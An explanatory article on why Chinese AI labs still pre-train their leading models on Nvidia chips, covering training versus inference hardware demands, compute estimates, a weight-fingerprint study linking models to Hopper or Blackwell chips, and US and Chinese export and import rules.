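# Why Chinese AI Labs Still Train Their Leading Models on Nvidia Chips

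## How AI models are trained and what the chips do

Chinese companies make some of the world's strongest AI models, and they train most of the leading ones on chips from the American company Nvidia. They do this even though the US government restricts Nvidia's sales to China and the Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips. On 10 August 2026 the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported after speaking to industry insiders that Chinese developers still trained the country's most advanced models on Nvidia chips. SCMP gave two reasons, according to a Mexican university's summary, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*. The first is that moving an established training operation to other chips takes a great deal of time and money. The second is that CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, is the standard in AI development, while the alternative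 from the Chinese company Huawei requires developers to rewrite and tune large amounts of code. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) says the newspaper also reported an exception. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had developed its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

The claim that Chinese labs still depend on Nvidia chips is about training their leading models. Chinese platforms, including Huawei's and Alibaba's, already run finished models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 for users, so a central question is why training is harder to move off Nvidia chips than running a finished model. The main developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group.

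### Accelerators and their software

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. This work splits into a huge number of small calculations that do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because it originally designed such chips to handle 3D scenes in video games, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs (neural processing units).

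Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-centre chips includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Huawei's Ascend family includes the 910B, 910C and 950. These chips differ in arithmetic speed, how much memory they carry, how fast that memory can feed the arithmetic units, and how fast one chip can send data to another. For example, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800 as similar to the H100, but with the links between chips in the same server cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules.

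CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, together with the libraries and tools built on it. It works only with Nvidia GPUs (ChinaTalk, *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*). Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks).

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing. The developer starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. The developer then trains the network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token.

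Pre-training repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions were from the real text. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. These results are called gradients. The chips pool their gradients, and a routine called the optimiser uses them to adjust each weight slightly. The next step cannot properly begin until the new weights are in place.

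Post-training teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions and do tasks. It used to take a tiny fraction of the computing that pre-training did. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it at 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. Post-training has since become more elaborate. The company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the experts.

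Inference means running the finished model to answer queries. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model must write many trial answers to be scored, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of that writing a critical bottleneck. Post-training therefore mixes training with inference, and a lab can do it on different chips from those it used for pre-training. A claim that a lab "trained" a model on Chinese chips means little unless the reader knows which stage it refers to. For example, Feng's (2026) report on a DeepSeek model and Huawei hardware, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, was about post-training.

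### What training requires of the hardware

The clearest difference between training a model and running it is how much memory each needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights. In the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, each weight takes one byte, so the whole model fits in the memory of nine 80-gigabyte H800s. Training needs much more memory. DeepSeek kept a master copy of the weights and the gradients in a more precise format, at four bytes per number, and its optimiser stored two running averages for each weight, at two bytes each. Together these take up roughly 8 terabytes, the entire memory of about 100 H800s, before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some of those results and recalculated them when they were needed.

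The chips also have to keep exchanging data. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists largely of many small sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. The 37 billion parameters that each token uses are called the active parameters. The experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens must travel between servers and back in layer after layer. This traffic would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that sends the data for one piece of work while the chips calculate another. They also set aside up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units just to handle the traffic.

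DeepSeek also adapted the model's design, as well as its code, to the H800's weaknesses. Connections between servers were several times slower than those inside a server, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers. A later move to a chip with different link speeds would favour different design choices.

Training can also fail because of numerical errors. Accelerators work faster with less precise numbers, but rounding errors build up when a chip adds thousands of products together. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, and in a preliminary test on matrices of random numbers the largest error reached nearly 2%. To reduce the error, its engineers moved the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements. Numerical problems can make the model's error shoot up in the middle of a run (a "loss spike"),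 and the lab may then have to go back to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. In the abstract of its V3 report, DeepSeek said the whole training run had no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks. New designs can make training unstable again. While developing V4, DeepSeek tried an existing method of widening the connections between layers and found that training frequently became unstable when many layers were stacked, so it added a mathematical constraint to keep the signals from growing.

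Hardware trouble has a similar effect. A run of this kind lasts for weeks or months, and the chips wait for one another at every step, so one slow chip delays the rest and one broken chip can stop them all.

### Why inference is easier to move

Inference has no backward pass, gradients or optimiser, and a crash loses some unfinished answers instead of days of work by a whole cluster. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips store intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. For DeepSeek-V3 the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. The chips must reread the cache for each new token but do relatively little arithmetic with it, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can write. A chip with mediocre arithmetic but decent memory can therefore be quite useful for inference.

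Large-scale inference still links many chips, and tokens travel between experts as they do in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek served V3 from groups of 32 H800s for reading the user's text and groups of 144 for writing the answer. But these groups are much smaller than a training cluster, and an operator can add or replace one without disturbing the others.

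This difference helps explain why Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in July 2026, even though Chinese chips had by then taken more than half of China's AI chip market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A company can buy thousands of Ascend chips to serve its users and still pre-train its models on Nvidia's, so market share is poor evidence of which chips are used for training.

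### How much computing a training run takes

A simple formula gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations in pre-training:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, because it multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass takes about four, because it does two calculations of the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradients of the weights. (Inference has only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much computation per token.) *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimisers, calls this the standard estimate and applies it to a single training step of Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and processed 67 million tokens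 per step. The result is about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. On 2,048 H100s running at a realistic speed, one step would take about 18 seconds, and a run over 15 trillion tokens would need more than 200,000 steps.

The time a training run takes depends on the number of operations and the chips' actual speed. Utilisation, or model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because the arithmetic units sometimes wait for memory or other chips, and because kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, are never perfectly efficient.

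DeepSeek-V3 makes a convenient example, since the company disclosed nearly everything the calculation needs. It is an old model by now.

| Quantity | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion) | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Theoretical speed of one H800, 16-bit numbers | about 989 trillion operations per second |
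| Speed at 35% utilisation | about 346 trillion operations per second |
| Chip-days needed | about 110,000 |
| Time on 2,048 H800s | about 54 days |

DeepSeek's count for pre-training is 2.664 million chip-hours, or 111,000 chip-days. The close match is expected, because the 35% utilisation figure is derived from those chip-hours. But the calculation does show that the disclosed model size, amount of text, number of chips and pre-training time of "less than two months" are consistent with an ordinary level of utilisation. DeepSeek says the chip-hours exclude its earlier research and trial runs, so the lab needed more computing than the table shows.

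The 35% also depends on how utilisation is calculated. The formula ignores attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues put the full computation for training V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, against 222 billion from the formula, which raises utilisation for the same run to about 39%. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, at which an H800 is in theory twice as fast, and measured against that higher speed the 35% falls to about 17%. Comparisons of utilisation between Nvidia and Huawei chips depend on the same choices.

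Models have grown considerably since then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. The 2,048 H800s would need about 158 days to train it at the same utilisation. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training K3 on the same cluster would take about eleven months.

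Few labs would wait that long, so they look for more chips or faster ones, or build a smaller model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of that South Korean model chose its design to fit a fixed budget of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200s. Halving utilisation lengthens training as much as halving the number of chips. If the software on a new kind of chip reached half the utilisation, V4-Pro's 158 days would become 317.

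## Which chips trained which Chinese models

DeepSeek named the chip, the number of chips and the hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, so its training time is easy to check. Chinese labs have published less about their newest models, and the evidence on those comes from partial disclosures, job advertisements, officials' remarks and, since November 2026, traces in the models' weights.

### What "trained on Nvidia chips" can mean

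A lab can use a different kind of chip to initialize, pre-train and post-train a model. Initialization generates the random weights with which pre-training begins and takes a negligible share of the computing. A model counts as pre-trained on Nvidia chips if they processed all or most of its trillions of pre-training tokens, whatever hardware the lab used for post-training.

The claim that Chinese labs still depend on Nvidia is mainly about pre-training. In June 2026 Shen wrote that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, though a lab that hasn't disclosed its hardware could still have used them. Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, was more definite in November, telling the news agency AFP that Chinese companies were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to China Money Network. He was describing the companies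 in general, not particular models or stages of training.

### What the labs disclose

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, tried to find out how often developers name their training chips. They took the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models. A program searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for terms associated with chip makers, such as "cuda" for Nvidia and "ascend" or "cann" for Huawei. A strong term could be enough to identify the chip maker, and a language model judged cases where the signals were weaker.

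Of the 3,876 models examined, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia chips, and more than 40% showed no sign of any chip. Nvidia therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of the models with identifiable hardware. Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Ascend chips.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Chinese developers increasingly mix in domestic chips. For the largest labs, the evidence is mostly press reports, such as those saying that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips and that Alibaba uses its in-house T-Head chips alongside Nvidia's. The paper also notes that some hardware information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, which a search of model pages, code and papers would miss.

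The count for Nvidia could also be too high, because a code repository may mention CUDA only in its instructions for running the finished model. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 names several chips but doesn't state which chips trained the model. According to 吕, Moonshot tested K3's ability to speed up kernels on Nvidia's H200 and on other suppliers' chips, and used Nvidia's L20 to run a compiler that K3 had written. These were tests of the finished model, so they are not evidence of what Moonshot used to pre-train it.

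Moonshot did not disclose which chips it used for K3's main pre-training run, how many it used, or the run's token count and chip-hours, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article by Tencent's technology news service on Wallstreetcn. The writer guessed that Moonshot had several thousand Hopper-class chips but no large installation of GB200s. Later evidence from K3's weights suggested that it was trained on GB200s or GB300s. Either the guess was wrong, or Moonshot began training K3 on different machines from those it used later.

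In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) read advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. In one, Zhipu said it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. They expect exceptions in the post-training of large models and the training of small ones. But they note that the advertisements do not show how many chips of each kind a lab has or what it does with them.

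### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

The most specific evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published on 12 November 2026. DePue looked for hardware fingerprints, which are numerical traces in a model's published weights that show what kind of chip created its starting values.

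The method relies on a side effect of how software generates random numbers. Before pre-training, a framework for building models, such as the widely used PyTorch, fills the weights with numbers that look random but all follow from a single starting number, the seed. The chip divides the billions of weights among many parallel workers called threads, each with its own sequence of numbers. Thread 1 writes its first number in position 1, thread 2 writes its first in position 2, and so on. When every thread has written one number, each moves ahead by the total number of threads and writes its next.

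The number of threads depends on the chip. A large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*). The H800 has 132 of these cores, and the Blackwell chips have more.

| Chips | Cores | Threads | Where thread 1 writes its second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H800, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | position 270,337 |
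| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | position 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | position 311,297 |

The same seed gives the weight at every position after 270,336 a different value on a Hopper chip than on a Blackwell chip. At position 300,000, for example, Hopper's thread 29,664 writes its second number, while Blackwell's thread 300,000 writes its first.

Training then overwrites most of these values, and the final weights have only a faint statistical relationship to them. But a language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and labs usually reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. Because those tokens are never used, training leaves their rows almost exactly as they started.

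Nobody outside the lab knows the seed, so DePue had to search for it. For each combination of seed and thread count, he calculated the starting weights it would have produced and compared them with the surviving traces. He tried about six trillion combinations and picked the best match for each model. He then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had kept out of the search, because the best match from such a large search will always appear to fit the data used to choose it.

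With trillions of tries, some wrong combinations fit fairly well by luck. DePue measures the strength of a match in sigma, the typical size of a random deviation. A match at least 7 sigma above the average occurs by luck about once in 800 billion tries, so a search of this size should produce several. Unemployment Labs expects the strongest chance match to reach about 8 sigma. For the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and even the weakest individual test reached 20. Luck cannot explain these results, so any error would have to come from another source, such as a different kind of chip that fills the weights in the same order.

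DePue also ran the process forwards on real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99. Of those, 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3 only 13 rows had survived, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

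### The record model by model

The table lists the models from the four labs that moved from Hopper to Blackwell. It names the chips that match the starting weights.

| Lab | Model | Released | Cores | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
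| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
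| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which fits Meituan's statement that it used other chips. So for nine of the ten labs in his main findings, the newest readable model began on Nvidia hardware. The Blackwell matches got most of the attention because of the export ban, but the Hopper matches are just as much evidence of dependence on Nvidia.

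A Hopper match does not identify a particular chip, because the H100 SXM, H800 and H200 all have 132 cores. DeepSeek said it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, and Moonshot said the same of Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The exact chip is unknown for the older MiniMax and Ant Group models.

DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed two to three months of training, and DeepSeek released it in April 2026, so the company must have had access to Blackwell chips by about the start of that year. This timing fits an earlier allegation. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (December 2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Ferreira's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) reported that US officials later made a similar allegation about Moonshot and K3. Neither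 the unnamed sources nor the officials published technical evidence.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and the result agreed with the developer in every case. Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, for example, gives a reading of 152 cores, and its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. This is good but not overwhelming evidence that labs normally start a model on the same kind of chip that trains it, which the whole argument depends on. A method that failed one time in twenty would still get all 24 right about three times in ten, and developers who announce their hardware have no reason to disguise it.

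### How many chips each run needed

DePue also estimated the size of each Blackwell run, assuming that the chips that started each model also trained it. He used the same formula as above, with 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The estimates don't include K3.1-Pro, which has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training. The six Blackwell models therefore probably represent five pre-training runs.

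| Model | Low estimate (Blackwell chips) | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The estimate for V4-Pro is also consistent with the 158 days that 2,048 H800s would have taken, if a Blackwell chip does about twice the work of an H800.

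The figure for K3 is less certain because Moonshot did not disclose the number of tokens. Antipov, writing four days after publication, gave about 4,500 chips for K3 and 12,000 for the five runs together, but the table's best estimates add up to 6,600 to 9,250. The two sets may come from different versions of the report. DePue has little confidence in the chip counts or the costs he derives from them. At roughly $70,000 per chip, he estimates that the largest cluster cost $150 million to $200 million.

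If the estimates are roughly right, a lab can pre-train a leading open-weight model on a few thousand Blackwell chips, far fewer than large cloud companies have. That figure excludes the research and trial runs that come before the final one.

### What the fingerprint leaves open

DePue says the fingerprint identifies the chip that created the weights, which suggests but does not prove that the same kind of chip trained them. Some coverage omitted this distinction. Owen notes that the news site TechCrunch described the models as trained on the restricted chips.

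A lab could generate a model's starting weights on a few Blackwell chips and train it on something else, but that adds a step with no obvious benefit. A lab that wanted to hide its use of banned chips would have reason to start the model on permitted hardware and then train it on Blackwell. Concealment is therefore a better reason to doubt a Hopper match than a Blackwell one. It is more plausible that a lab trained on a mixture of chips. If DeepSeek did part of V4's training on Huawei chips, as some press reports say, the starting weights would look the same.

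The one known alternative to Blackwell is the MI300X, a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. An operator can set it up to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then fills the weights in the same order. To tell the two makers apart, he used tiny differences in how their chips carry out one calculation. In V4-Flash he found 377 values where the results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them, AMD's in none, and neither in 14.

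The same test could not settle the question for the other five models. DePue thinks they are very unlikely to have been trained on AMD chips, because a lab would have had to switch off the same odd number of units on every chip it used. That seems right, especially since two different Blackwell core counts appear across the four labs. The MI300X is also under US export restrictions, so if the chips were AMD's, the claim about Nvidia would be weaker, but the hardware would be no easier for a Chinese lab to obtain.

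The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese labs can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so a Blackwell match does not show that anyone smuggled chips into China or broke US law.

DePue published code and sample weights for five models, including DeepSeek-V3, so that others could repeat some of the comparisons. Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, notes that releasing code is not the same as an independent replication, and by mid-November neither Jones nor Antipov knew of one. Jones also cites PyTorch's documentation, which warns that the same seed can give different numbers on different platforms or software versions. A convincing replication therefore has to specify the software as well as the chip. But software differences would tend to destroy a real match, and it is hard to see how they could create a false one that is identical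 in every bit across hundreds of rows.

The four labs do not appear to have answered the study in public, and DeepSeek had not replied to an earlier allegation either. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical traces before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If DeepSeek did try to remove them, it missed the ones the study found. Now that the method is public, a lab could probably avoid leaving a fingerprint by generating its starting weights on an ordinary processor, so a missing fingerprint will be weaker evidence in future models than in those released before November 2026.

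### Models that are hard to classify

Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code, a programming model, six weeks before K3. Most of its weights date from the Kimi K2 era and match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. This is likely because a component added to an existing model needs its own random starting values, which carry the trace of the chip the lab is using at the time. Moonshot therefore pre-trained K2.7-Code largely on Hopper chips and later extended it on Blackwell ones. K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, which have a different number of cores from the B200 and B300, so Moonshot seems to have used at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

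K2.7-Code also shows that a model keeps its old fingerprint when a lab continues training old weights on new chips. The Hopper results for Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu therefore have several possible explanations. These companies may have had no Blackwell chips to train on, built their recent models on older weights, or kept their Blackwell chips for models whose weights they have not published. Alibaba previewed one such model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, in July 2026, and DePue's method cannot test it until the weights are available. The Hopper results are good evidence that these labs began training the tested models on Nvidia chips, but they don't reliably show which chips the labs have now.

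Ríos and colleagues found Ascend chips in the training documents of only one notable lab, Zhipu, yet Zhipu's newest readable GLM model matches Hopper. The simplest explanation is that the two findings are about different models. Zhipu trained GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues estimate is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. Zhipu could well have moved a small image generator to Ascend while it continued to pre-train its main language models on Nvidia chips.

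Zhipu may also have started a GLM model on Hopper chips and done much of the training on Ascend, or built it on weights from an earlier Hopper model. And the "newest readable" model may not be the newest one, because a GLM model that Zhipu started on Ascend chips would contain no Nvidia fingerprint to read and could drop out of the comparison, leaving an older Hopper model as the newest. So the Hopper match does not disprove Zhipu's use of Chinese chips. But success with one small model is not evidence about a company's largest ones, and Zhipu's advertisement claims full domestic training only for GLM-Image.

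LongCat-2.0 is the reverse case. The absence of a fingerprint agrees with Meituan's account, but it cannot show which chips Meituan used instead.

### Closed models

The fingerprint method needs published weights, so it does not work on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Disclosure is also poor for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models records training hardware for only 38% of them, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer.

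ByteDance is the most important gap in the evidence, since it is one of China's largest AI developers and keeps its main models closed. Its job advertisements show that it works with both Nvidia and Chinese chips. One role was to build its main inference software with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, an Nvidia library for running language models. Another, on its Seed research team, gave priority to applicants who knew how to speed up inference, training or communication on chips from Huawei or Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. The first advertisement is direct evidence only about inference, and the second does not establish whether ByteDance has pre-trained a large model on Chinese chips.

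Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. By DePue's estimates, that is more than ten times what Kimi K3 needed. The cluster makes Nvidia the likelier choice for ByteDance's largest training runs, but it could also be used to serve users, so it does not show which chips trained any particular model.

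## How Chinese labs get Nvidia chips

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, as ByteDance does with its cluster in Malaysia. Chinese developers still use chips they bought while US rules allowed it, and some link large numbers of Nvidia's weaker desktop workstation chips. All of these methods can be legal. US officials, analysts and news reports also describe smuggling, which Nvidia has disputed in at least one prominent case.

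### US export rules, chip by chip

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, needed a licence. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering chips that, like the A100 and H100, were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which restricted chips by arithmetic speed regardless of link speed. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, therefore kept fast links and memory but had only about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed.

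| Chips | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence required since August 2022, in practice a ban |
| A800, H800 | Legal until the October 2023 rule took effect |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025; licences available again from August 2025, with 15% of revenue going to the US government |
| H200 | Effectively banned until January 2026; then licensed case by case, with 25% of sales going to the US government |
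| B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | Never allowed |

The H200 is the strongest Nvidia chip that Washington has agreed to license for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, provides the legal basis and sets strict conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. Production for China may not take up factory capacity that US orders need, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

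The controls also depend on where a company is headquartered. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips in any country. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, after some companies began to doubt that the requirement still applied.

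### Beijing's limits on imports

Chinese labs need Beijing's approval as well as a US licence to import H200s. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but the government was reluctant to increase the country's reliance on US technology. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so if the chips got there lawfully, they had already met US export requirements.

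That is a lot of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and 600,000 H200s would make nearly 300 clusters of that size.

Some H200s reached the mainland. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university's procurement result from 21 October listed two of them at 437,350 yuan each (a little over $60,000). By the end of that month, a mainland seller was quoting about three times as much for an eight-chip server as a year earlier, though the quote doesn't prove that anyone paid it.

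Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

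The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion pays for roughly 96,000 H200s, about a sixth of the reported 600,000. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

### Chips bought while they were legal

DeepSeek and Moonshot said they trained DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy freely until late 2023. A lab that bought its H800s from Nvidia then has now had them for about three years and can't lawfully order more. Recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and others show signs of Hopper chips, which could be H800s from that period, H200s or smuggled H100s.

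The fingerprints don't match the H20, the main data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell in China after 2023, because they show 132 processor cores and the H20 has 78. The H20 would also be a poor choice for pre-training. At equal utilisation, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H800, so 2,048 H20s would need almost three years to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the same number of H800s could do in 158 days. The H20 is much better at inference, because it has 96 gigabytes of fast memory.

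Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, in an interview for *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Many of those chips are no use for the largest training runs, so the share is a better measure of how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies have than of whether they can train a leading model on them.

### Renting chips abroad

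US export law traditionally covered the movement of goods, software and technology, but not remote use of someone else's computer. BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in a third country could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the chips could be in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", China Money Network reports.

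The main condition was that another company owned the chips. ByteDance's own Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence to receive a shipment of B200s, but a Malaysian operator without Chinese owners could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. After training, the customer only needs to bring home the model's weights, which are small enough to move easily. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

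A Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

Hutong's Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, put the overseas amount at about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Before the US changed the rules, it expected that amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to Kok and colleagues. If the 30% and one million estimates are both right, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s in total. This total is rough because the two organisations may count different things.

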